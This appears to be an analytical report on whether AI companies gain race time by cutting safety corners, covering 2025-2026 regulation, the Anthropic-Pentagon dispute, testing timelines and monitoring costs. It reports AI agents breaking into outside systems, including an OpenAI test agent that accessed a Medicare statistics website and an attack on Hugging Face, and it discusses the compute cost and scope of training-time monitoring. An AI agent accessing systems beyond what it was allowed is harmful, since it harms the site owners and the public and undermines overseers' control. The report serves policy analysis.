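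Rules also cost money to follow, and a fixed cost burdens small companies most. Suppose compliance costs $5 million a year whatever the company's size. OpenAI was spending that much roughly every half hour in mid-2026, while Character.AI earned little more than $5 million in its best month. If the careless developer is large and the careful one is small, such a rule could increase the careless one's advantage. Lawmakers can avoid this by exempting small companies, as California did for the heaviest duties in SB 53.

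Four responses from 2025 and 2026 show how differently general rules can work:

| Response | Failure behind it | Strength of the link | Whom it binds | Did careful companies already comply? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 243 | Suicides of teenagers who had confided in chatbots | Strong | Operators of companion chatbots | Largely |
| EU ban on "nudification" tools | Grok's sexualised images | Strong | Companies offering AI systems in the EU, and their users | Probably |
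| Australia's planned AI law | OpenAI's breach of a Medicare website | Moderate | AI companies, with details to come | Unclear |
| White House Accord | Break-ins by AI agents | Weak to moderate | Six companies, voluntarily | Mostly |

### California's chatbot law

Senator Steve Padilla introduced SB 243 in January 2025, three months after Megan Garcia sued Character.AI over her son's death, and Garcia campaigned for the bill. The governor signed it that October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026. New York's similar law had taken effect two months earlier.

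SB 243 requires companies to tell users that a companion chatbot is not human if they might otherwise be misled. Companies must also have a procedure for responding to suicidal thoughts, such as referring the user to a crisis line. If they know a user is a minor, they must remind the user every three hours to take a break and take steps to keep the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images. People harmed by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

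A careful company would already have had most of this in place. Character.AI and OpenAI also had most of it by January 2026, because they made changes after families sued them. Much of the remaining work probably fell on smaller makers of companion apps, whether or not their products had hurt anyone.

On the day he signed SB 243, California's governor vetoed AB 1064, a bill that would have made the whole industry lose customers. It would have kept children from using companion chatbots that were foreseeably capable of certain harms, including encouraging self-harm.

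### The EU's ban on nudification tools

The European Commission proposed amendments to the EU's AI Act in November 2025, before the Grok scandal. Legislators added the ban on nudification tools afterwards, so the ban is strongly linked to the scandal. It covers tools made to create sexual images of real people without their consent, as well as general systems that lack reasonable safeguards against creating such images. Companies that break the AI Act's bans risk fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide revenue, whichever is higher.

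This rule is close to the ideal one in the first table because it requires what Grok's main rivals were already doing when Reuters tested them in early 2026. The amendments also postponed the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems by more than a year, which gave many companies more time.

The ban took effect in the first week of December 2026, 11 months after the scandal, and it doesn't punish what Grok had already done. Vergnolle questions whether Europe needed a new rule when it could have vigorously enforced the ones it had. The choice affects how much X is delayed relative to its competitors, because a penalty under the existing Digital Services Act would fall on X alone. The Commission had still not decided that case when the new ban began to apply to everyone.

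### Australia and the Medicare breach

In June 2026, an agent that OpenAI was testing on research into public spending on medicines broke into a statistics website run for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Mitchell (2026), in *Experts urge tighter AI controls after Medicare breach*, reports that the agent accessed aggregate health statistics and file names. OpenAI said it had no indication that the agent had accessed patients' personal details.

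OpenAI did not tell the Australian government about the breach until September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese then ordered a rapid review, and on 10 November he accepted all 18 of its recommendations. He called the breach's direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026).

Albanese's government plans to create an AI safety regulator that could impose large penalties on companies that break mandatory safety rules, refuse independent checks of their models or fail to report cybersecurity incidents quickly. It had not yet passed the necessary laws. New AI laws could start in 2027 (The Straits Times' *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026)). The review was more cautious about reporting, advising the government only to "consider" a mandatory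 deadline, as quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026).

OpenAI's breach probably sped up these plans but didn't start them. The government was already taking a harder line on AI before it disclosed the breach, according to The News International's *Australia escalates AI crackdown after OpenAI bot breaches health database* (2026).

The effect on competition will depend on which proposals become law. The review suggested a criminal offence of failing to prevent harm, which a company would commit if its model did something harmful that the company had not taken reasonable steps to stop. A careful developer would have a defence, so the offence would mainly threaten careless ones.

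A duty to report incidents, by contrast, would bind every developer, and those that search their records most thoroughly would have the most to report. Even careful companies may not already meet such a standard. California's SB 53 sets a 15-day reporting deadline, but its definition of a critical incident mostly requires death, injury or a catastrophic risk, so it probably would not have covered the Medicare breach. OpenAI's slow reporting was only part of the problem in that case, since emails and texts also show delays within the Australian government (Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026)).

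Albanese gave no direct answer when asked whether OpenAI had avoided criminal charges because it had not technically broken the law. As in Europe, one company's failure has so far led to plans for rules on all companies, but no penalty for the one that failed.

### The White House Accord

Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI (now part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September 2026. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred name for AI in general (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). They agreed to monitor their models, set up an internal team to make sure the controls work, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the results.

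The accord originally had no deadlines. The companies agreed on dates in December, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists:

| Due by | What each company promised |
|---|---|
| End of December 2026 | An in-house team that checks the safety of its models |
| End of December 2026 | An outside auditor under contract |
| End of December 2026 | A public schedule for introducing technical safety controls |
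| End of January 2027 | Basic company standards for those controls |
| End of January 2027 | If possible, a compliance review by independent board members |

The auditors have no deadline. The commitments are voluntary and carry no penalties, so a company that ignored them would risk embarrassment and perhaps a stricter law later. Basu (2026) summed up the terms in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

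The accord came two months after OpenAI disclosed the attack on Hugging Face and four days after the company's second training pause, so the incidents probably influenced it. But the administration was already moving in this direction seven weeks before the disclosure. On 2 June, Trump signed an order setting up a voluntary government review of the most advanced models before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

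OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had safety teams long before the accord, and outside organisations had tested their models. xAI probably has more to build, given how small its safety team reportedly was in 2025. But a company can hire an auditor and form a team without interrupting training, so the accord is unlikely to delay xAI much relative to the other three.

Gan applied the racing model to the accord and found that it would not slow the race, because each company would still gain as much from speeding up. In the model's main scenario, companies spend 5% of their computing power on safety and 50% on capability research, with a 75% probability of catastrophe. If audits led them all to raise the safety share to 25%, the probability would fall to about 54%. But the companies would also raise the research share to 75%, because safer technology makes speed less dangerous. With the same safety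 share and a common limit on research, the probability would be about 4%.

If all companies comply equally, they also arrive in the same order as they would have anyway. The audits could change that order if customers, investors or regulators learned which company had done badly and held that company back. But Gan points out that the accord doesn't require companies to publish the results, so a careless developer could receive a critical audit without losing any business.

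### Do careful companies gain from a rival's failure?

There is a good argument that backlash should hurt a careless developer more than its careful rivals. A company that already meets a new standard can keep working while the careless one catches up. It may also win customers who have become nervous about the careless company, and hire researchers who no longer want to work there.

The strongest evidence that backlash falls on the careless developer is that Waymo kept expanding while Cruise's driverless cars were off the road after a crash. Evidence from AI companies is much weaker. ChatGPT kept gaining users after the Raine family sued OpenAI, and the scandal over Grok's images may even have attracted people to the app.

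Anthropic had higher revenue than OpenAI in the second quarter of 2026, but that quarter ended before the attack on Hugging Face. A later increase in Anthropic's lead would also be hard to interpret, because customers choose models for price and ability as well as safety. Anthropic's own models had broken into outside systems too, so customers who wanted to avoid companies with such incidents had few alternatives.

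Some researchers change employers for safety reasons. In May 2024 Jan Leike, who co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future superhuman AI, resigned, saying that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic the same month. Several people who led safety or ethics work also left OpenAI before or during the summer of 2026, but there is no public count of how many joined rivals or how many did so because of the break-ins.

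When safety staff leave a careless developer, their departure could slow it in a race, because it would have to replace experienced people. It could also speed the developer up by removing the employees most likely to argue for a delay. At OpenAI, researchers' concerns helped persuade the company to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, and a company without such researchers might have released it on time.

### When the government punished a company for its restrictions

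A government can also penalize a developer for being cautious. In 2026 the Pentagon cut off Anthropic because the company would not drop two limits on the military's use of Claude.

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025 (Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026)). Anthropic loosened some of its usual terms for national security work but still prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told his department to require AI suppliers to allow "any lawful use". On 24 February he gave Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

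On 3 March, Hegseth declared the use of Claude in his department's systems a "significant supply chain risk". Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that three days later the department ordered staff to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days. Trump also banned Anthropic's products across the government.

The Pentagon argued that it couldn't rely on a supplier whose restrictions might interfere with military operations, for example if a model refused an instruction or shut down in the middle of a mission. It also didn't want a private company's rules to be stricter than the law. Anthropic replied that AI was not yet reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that domestic mass surveillance would violate fundamental rights. It also accused the government of retaliating against it for its views on AI safety.

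The Pentagon could have ended the contract and bought from another supplier without giving Anthropic a damaging label. But Claude was already part of systems run by the Pentagon and its contractors, so ending one contract would not have removed it from all of them.

Anthropic had to sue in two courts because Hegseth had used two different laws, and the courts reached different results.

| Restriction | Court | Result |
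|---|---|---|
| Exclusion of Claude from the military's systems and contractors' work for the Pentagon | Federal appeals court in Washington | Upheld 2–1 on 25 September |
| Second risk designation, under a different law | Federal court in San Francisco | Struck down on 27 August |
| Ban on Anthropic across the federal government | Federal court in San Francisco | Blocked |
| Order barring military contractors from any business with Anthropic | Federal court in San Francisco | Blocked |

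In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin found that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and called its supply chain risk designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the appeals court majority in Washington rejected the retaliation claim and considered the designation reasonable after Anthropic's refusal. The majority also wrote of the "deeply sobering prospect" that overly constrained models could cause military operations to fail.

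On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026), the company argues that the ruling gives the defence secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, even without evidence of hostility or bad motive, and that Hegseth skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress requires. The request was still pending on 20 November, when Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably agree to hear the case. The court had reversed rulings in favour of the executive branch in three major cases since 2018.

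Anthropic says the dispute has cost it billions of dollars in lost business. The original $200 million contract was a small part of that, worth less than two days of the company's revenue in the second quarter of 2026. That was the first full quarter after the designation, and any loss did not stop the company from overtaking OpenAI. There is no public evidence that the dispute delayed a model.

Anthropic's refusal may also have won it customers. OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on 27 February. The next day, American users uninstalled the ChatGPT app almost four times as often as the day before, and downloads of Claude rose by about half, according to the analytics company Sensor Tower. This is some of the clearest evidence of consumers switching AI developers on principle, but the figures cover only one day, and people were reacting to a dispute over military use rather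 than an accident.

The dispute doesn't show that the government punishes companies for testing thoroughly, because Anthropic's limits applied to what customers could do with Claude, and the company could have dropped them without changing how it trained the model. But the government treated xAI very differently. xAI was in the middle of the scandal over Grok's images when Hegseth announced that the military would use Grok, and six weeks later he gave Anthropic his ultimatum. If a cautious company loses business while a careless one gains it, government pressure increases the careless company's advantage.

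### How far will Washington go?

In late September, after Chinese President Xi Jinping visited Washington, Trump said the United States would not be "putting on brakes" on AI development because it was far ahead of China. Condon reports that the two presidents had agreed to share information on the dangers of AI, and that the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic had called for a slowdown. If both companies meant it, they may have wanted a rule that bound everyone, so that neither would lose ground by slowing down.

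The administration has also tried to limit state AI regulation. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99–1 to strip a budget bill of a proposed ban on enforcing state AI laws. That December, Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal them. The National Policy Framework for AI (White House, 2026), still a proposal, asks Congress to override many state AI laws but leave states free to protect children.

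If Congress adopted that division, SB 243 would probably survive, but SB 53's rules for frontier developers would be at greater risk. Without SB 53, careful developers would probably still plan for catastrophic risks and investigate incidents, so they would gain little, but a careless developer could stop doing both. California's lawsuit against OpenAI might continue even then, because it relies on public nuisance and unfair competition laws that weren't written for AI.

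The November 2026 elections make a federal override less certain. Democrats won both houses of Congress and will take control in January 2027. *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026), an analysis by the publication Transformer, judged that strong AI legislation had become much more likely. But Trump can veto a bill, and Congress needs a two-thirds majority in each house to overrule him.

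Congress can investigate a company without Trump's signature. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), expects AI to be at the top of the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. A new law would probably apply to every large developer, while a subpoena goes to a particular company and takes up its managers' and engineers' time. OpenAI is an obvious target because it had the most serious known incident, though a few months of hearings would probably take up much less of its time than its own pauses did.

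## How much time does cutting corners save, and how does that compare with the delays?

OpenAI lost an estimated three to seven weeks of work on its main models to pauses in 2026. National bans and chatbot lawsuits have not visibly delayed any developer's next model. The time developers save by cutting corners is harder to measure, because companies rarely publish it. In the best-documented case, the testing of GPT-4o in May 2024, OpenAI probably saved about three weeks.

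### How long did OpenAI test GPT-4o?

OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, a day before Google's annual developer conference. *Before Mira Murati’s surprise exit from OpenAI, staff grumbled its o1 model* (Kahn, Goldman and Hays, 2024) cites former and current employees who said that Google's event largely determined the date. The Raine family alleges in its *First Amended Complaint* that OpenAI had planned to release the model later that year but brought the launch forward.

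Three people told the Washington Post (reprinted in the Sun Journal) that OpenAI compressed its Preparedness Framework evaluations into a single week despite employees' complaints. These evaluations look for catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons. A member of the company's preparedness team confirmed the one-week timeline. He thought a week was enough, but admitted that it was "not the best way to do it".

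The team had prepared for the short deadline. It held dry runs, booked human evaluators in several cities, and agreed on a fallback plan with OpenAI's leaders in April. If the tests found anything alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that the team had already tested.

Kahn and colleagues heard a slightly different account from their source, who said that safety staff had nine days, worked more than 20 hours a day, and asked for more time. Mira Murati, then the chief technology officer, told the staff the date could not change. They had not entirely finished their work at launch, but had preliminarily found that the model was safe. A researcher later found that GPT-4o might exceed OpenAI's limit for how persuasive a model could be. OpenAI attributed that finding to a flaw in the later tests.

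OpenAI denies that it based its release date on a competitor's schedule. A spokesperson said the company "didn't cut corners on our safety process", but also promised to allow more time in future.

Some of the testing took place outside that single week. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes more than 100 outside testers who worked on successive versions of the model from early March, about ten weeks before the launch, to late June, six weeks after it. The testing after launch isn't in itself evidence of a premature release, because the last phase covered a voice feature that OpenAI had held back.

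### How many weeks did that save?

The lawsuits claim the largest time saving. The Raines say OpenAI compressed "months" of planned testing into a week, and Tech Justice Law Project's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) repeats the claim. But the Raines attribute it to "reports", and neither the Post nor Kahn and colleagues say how long OpenAI had planned to test. The claim of "months" is weakly supported unless OpenAI's internal records show that it planned to test for that long.

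A later standard is a better yardstick. The blogger miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, quotes the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, under which at least 20 business days, or four weeks, is appropriate for most evaluations of the gravest risks. Compared with that, OpenAI saved 19 to 21 days. If it would otherwise have tested for three weeks, it saved about two weeks, and if it had planned two months, it saved almost eight weeks.

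The weeks saved brought forward GPT-4o's release, which helps less in a research race than training a model weeks earlier. OpenAI had already trained GPT-4o, and researchers could have begun work on the next model while the safety team finished testing. Longer testing would have delayed revenue and publicity, but it would have delayed the next model only if both projects needed the same people or chips.

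OpenAI might also have missed the problem at the centre of the lawsuits even with more time. The Raines point out that GPT-4o scored 100% on a test of whether it refused to give self-harm instructions, apparently because each test used a single prompt. When OpenAI retested it with longer conversations for the launch of GPT-5, the score fell to 73.5%. OpenAI says in its court filing that GPT-4o passed thorough mental health testing before release (1001rss' *OpenAI denies allegations that ChatGPT is to blame for a teenager's suicide*). Both claims can be true if the tests were too short to resemble Adam Raine's conversations. Another three weeks of the same tests would have given the same result, but a test with longer conversations might have exposed the weakness.

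### Is testing getting shorter?

| Model | Released | Reported testing time | What the figure covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 6 months | Safety testing before release |
| GPT-4o | May 2024 | 7 to 9 days | Mainly tests for catastrophic risks |
| o3 | April 2025 | Days | Time that testers had with the model |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 4 weeks | Access for METR, an outside evaluator |

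The contrast between GPT-4 and o3 comes from a Financial Times investigation, which The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development* summarises. Testers told the newspaper that they lacked resources and their work had become less thorough. OpenAI replied that it used automated tools and tested models that were nearly final (City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*). Automation can shorten a test without making it worse, so the fall from six months to days can't all be counted as time saved by cutting corners. The GPT-5 row also shows that testing time hasn't fallen steadily.

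OpenAI may also have saved time on o1, which it released in September 2024. Kahn and colleagues report that many staff thought the model wasn't ready, and that a team was still refining its answers and safety after the launch, a step OpenAI normally finishes before release. Two members of the board's safety committee said the release had shown rigorous evaluation. Nobody has published how many weeks, if any, OpenAI saved.

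The evidence about Google concerns paperwork more than testing. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 without a *model card*, the document that describes a model's abilities and safety tests. It told Fortune (2025) that it had tested the model before release and that a report was "forthcoming". OpenAI had published the equivalent document for its Deep Research tool weeks late. Publishing late by itself saves a company only the wait for the document, but outsiders can't check whether the company also saved time on the tests.

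Outside evaluators complain that several companies give them too little time to test models. *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie et al., 2026) reports that evaluators often have little time, limited access to the model and too little information, all of which can make their results less reliable. In July 2026, some testers said they had days with a model when they used to have weeks (Axios, *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, 2026). Testers often share one connection to the model, with a usage cap, so a week of access may allow much less than a week of work.

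In late June 2026 the US government asked OpenAI to release its newest model in stages to allow time for safety evaluations (Center for AI Safety's *Fable 5 Restrictions Lifted & OpenAI Limits GPT-5.6 Release*). If officials ask every developer to do the same, a company will save less time by cutting its own tests, because its model will have to wait for the official ones anyway.

### What does monitoring cost?

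Developers can also save time by monitoring their models less closely during training. OpenAI estimated in August 2026 that monitoring uses roughly 20% extra compute, but that figure applies only to the inference it monitors, so research as a whole slows by much less than 20%.

Developers also use computing power to update a model during training and to run experiments that need no monitoring. OpenAI requires the new system for RL training and evaluations in which models at the level of GPT-5.6 Sol or above use tools, and for all tool-using inference with Astra. The company describes the overhead as a cost of internal research, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*. The extra computing power is therefore

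20% × monitored inference's share of research computing

OpenAI hasn't published that share. If it is 10%, monitoring adds 2% to the total, and a year's research takes about 53 weeks with the same chips. If it is 30%, monitoring adds 6%, and the research takes about 55 weeks. A developer that skipped all of this monitoring would save one to three weeks a year, or less if it had chips to spare.

False alarms can add to the time that safety measures take. OpenAI expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot rule out a serious security violation within 30 minutes of an alert. The company hasn't said how often such pauses happen.

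Before the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI mainly monitored the work it considered most dangerous, and did not cover every run in which models used tools. This saved it part of those one to three weeks a year. Monitoring every such run would have made an attack easier to stop early, but would not have fixed the weak barriers around the models.

### What did xAI gain by running turbines without a permit?

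Cutting corners can save a developer more time on construction than on testing. In 2024 xAI built Colossus, a data centre in Memphis, Tennessee, in 122 days by its own account. The local grid couldn't yet supply enough electricity, so the company brought in gas turbines and ran them without an air pollution permit. In spring 2025, the Southern Environmental Law Center, an advocacy group, published aerial photographs showing 35 turbines.

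xAI treated the turbines as temporary equipment that could run for up to 364 days without a permit. The law centre argued that no such exemption applied to turbines of this size. xAI had applied for a permit for 15 of them in January 2025, and the county health department granted it on 2 July.

The permit therefore took between 22 and 26 weeks. If xAI had applied only after finishing the building, it would have been delayed by that whole period. If it had applied on the first day of construction, about 17 of those weeks would have overlapped with the building work, and the delay would have been only five to nine weeks. Compared with waiting for the grid, the turbines saved xAI more time than that.

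The legal consequences came too late to undo this time saving. xAI trained Grok 3 at the site and released it in February 2025. In June, the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, gave notice that it intended to sue over the pollution. In January 2026, the US Environmental Protection Agency declined to exempt such turbines from permit rules. Campaigners have challenged turbines that xAI set up across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi, as well.

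A permit requirement causes delay only if officials enforce it. California could stop Cruise by suspending permits the company already held, but xAI started running turbines in Memphis without a permit, and nobody stopped them before the county approved some of them.

### How much are a few weeks worth?

OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and GPT-6 Astra 56 weeks later. Going by the version numbers, it released a new model about every eight weeks in between. A two-week delay is about 25% of the usual time between updates, but less than 4% of the time between the two generations. For a four-week delay, the figures are about 50% and 7%, respectively.

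The lead changes hands at a similar pace. If GPT-6 Astra surpassed Anthropic's best models on its release in September 2026, OpenAI's lead lasted less than 11 weeks, because an Anthropic model ranked first again by 17 November. A four-week delay could keep a company out of first place for a large part of such a period.

Epoch AI, a research organisation, estimated in early 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of seven months since 2023. A four-week delay would remove about an eighth of that lead.

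But the value of saving a week also depends on the date. OpenAI's shorter testing of GPT-4o let it present the model one day before Google's event. A two-day delay would have lost OpenAI the publicity it wanted, while a further three weeks might have mattered much less.

### How long were the delays?

| Case | Length | What it affected | Who imposed it | Lag after the conduct | Relative delay in development |
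|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT in Italy, 2023 | 4 weeks | Sales in one country, perhaps 2% of revenue | Regulator | 4 months after launch | None visible |
| DeepSeek in South Korea, 2025 | 10 weeks | New downloads in one country | Regulator, with DeepSeek's agreement | About 4 weeks after R1's release | None visible |
| Grok in Indonesia, 2026 | 3 weeks | Website and app in one country, perhaps 5% of users | Government | Within 2 weeks of the surge | None visible |
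| Raine family's suit against OpenAI | No halt | Safeguards in ChatGPT | No order yet | 15 months after GPT-4o's launch | None visible |
| OpenAI's pauses, 2026 | 3 to 7 weeks in total | Main line of models | OpenAI | Days to weeks after each failure | 0 to 4 weeks against Anthropic, 3 to 7 against Google and Meta |
| xAI's turbines in Memphis | No halt before the permit | Power for training | Nobody | About a year until the permit | None visible |
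| Cruise, 2023–24 | More than 13 months | All driverless service | California, then Cruise elsewhere | 22 days | Nearly all of it, against Waymo |
| Uber, 2018 | 9 months | All road tests | Uber, then Arizona | Immediate | Up to 9 months |

Governments acted fastest against products in their own countries, where the companies had little business to lose. In Italy and Indonesia, the loss was equal to at most about a day of the company's worldwide business. The long delays in development all involved self-driving cars.

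The comparison between OpenAI and Anthropic may change. On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive wrote that the company had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security could keep up (Eadicicco, 2026, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*). A company loses market access when it pauses releases, but its training can continue. The pause could let OpenAI regain customers, just as Anthropic could gain them while OpenAI held back Astra.

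### Does cutting the corner still pay?

The next table applies the break-even rule to three cases, first with assumptions that favour cutting the corner and then with ones that favour care. The expected loss is the combined chance multiplied by the relative delay. The chances and the length of a court-ordered halt over GPT-4o are guesses.

| Case | Assumptions | Weeks saved | Combined chance | Relative delay | Expected loss | Does it pay? |
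|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o's short testing | Weak backlash | 8 | 5% | 4 weeks | 0.2 weeks | Yes |
| GPT-4o's short testing | Strong backlash | 2 | 25% | 12 weeks | 3 weeks | No |
| A year without full monitoring | Weak backlash | 3 | 25% | 3 weeks | 0.75 weeks | Yes |
| A year without full monitoring | Strong backlash | 1 | 90% | 7 weeks | 6.3 weeks | No |
| Cruise's silence about the crash | Weak backlash | 3 | 30% | 30 weeks | 9 weeks | No |
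| Cruise's silence about the crash | Strong backlash | 3 | 90% | 59 weeks | 53 weeks | No |

**For GPT-4o**, whether cutting corners saves time overall depends mainly on how likely a court is to order a halt in time. With three weeks saved and a possible 12-week halt, the expected delay exceeds the time saved only if that chance is above 25%. So far it looks much lower. The Raines sued 67 weeks after GPT-4o's launch and 19 days after OpenAI released GPT-5, so their lawsuit could not have delayed GPT-5. A court might still delay a later model, but no plaintiff is known to have won such an order.

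**For monitoring**, the delay comes quickly because the company stops its own work, so the chance of a serious accident matters most. If skipping full monitoring saves two weeks and an accident delays work by five, skipping it saves time on average only when the chance of an accident is below 40%. The historical rate is lower. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI first paused parts of its development over safety in August 2026, so this has happened in one of the four years since ChatGPT came out, or 25%. But older models could do much less damage on their own, so that record probably understates the present risk.

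The rule also needs a correction because careful developers have accidents too. Suppose full monitoring would cut the yearly chance of a five-week pause from 60% to 30%. Skipping it then adds only 30 percentage points of risk, an expected loss of 1.5 weeks, so a developer who saved two weeks by skipping it would still gain half a week on average. Anthropic's own incidents and training halt suggest that this correction could be large.

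The result also depends on which rival OpenAI is compared with. If OpenAI lost only two weeks relative to Anthropic, the two weeks it saved by skipping monitoring would at least offset the loss. The same decision could have set it back several weeks relative to Google, which has reported no halt.

Under any plausible assumptions, Cruise could expect to lose more time than it saved by staying silent about the crash. The low estimate of the delay assumes that California would have kept the cars off the road for half as long even if Cruise had been frank from the start. Even on that estimate, silence would have saved time on average only if the chance of discovery had been below 10%, which is implausible because the crash was on video.

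The Memphis turbines are the opposite case. If they saved xAI 22 weeks, a penalty with a one-in-five chance of arriving in time would have to delay the company by more than two years to cancel the gain on average. If they saved only five weeks, the delay would still have to be almost six months.

### Which cases are missing?

Most corner-cutting that goes unpunished probably never becomes public. A company that skips a test and has no accident has no reason to mention it, and its employees may have signed confidentiality agreements. The known cases therefore make punishment look more likely than it is. They may also exaggerate the time saved, since much of the evidence comes from unhappy employees and from families suing the company.

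Harms that testing prevented are also missing. When a safety team finds a fault before release, the public sees only a late product or nothing at all. This hides one of the main benefits of careful work, that it can prevent an accident and the pause that follows.

Fear of liability may slow companies without appearing in any list of penalties. If worry about lawsuits or regulators contributed to Google's alleged refusal to release the chatbot that Character.AI's founders had built there, then fear of legal action delayed Google without anyone bringing a case. Such decisions could cause far more delay in total than Italy's block or South Korea's suspension, but companies rarely explain them, and they mostly slow cautious companies.

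The largest cases are still open. California, Florida and eight other states are suing OpenAI, and none had won an order against its training by early December 2026. If one won a six-month halt, OpenAI would lose roughly four to nine times as much development time as it lost to its own pauses that year.
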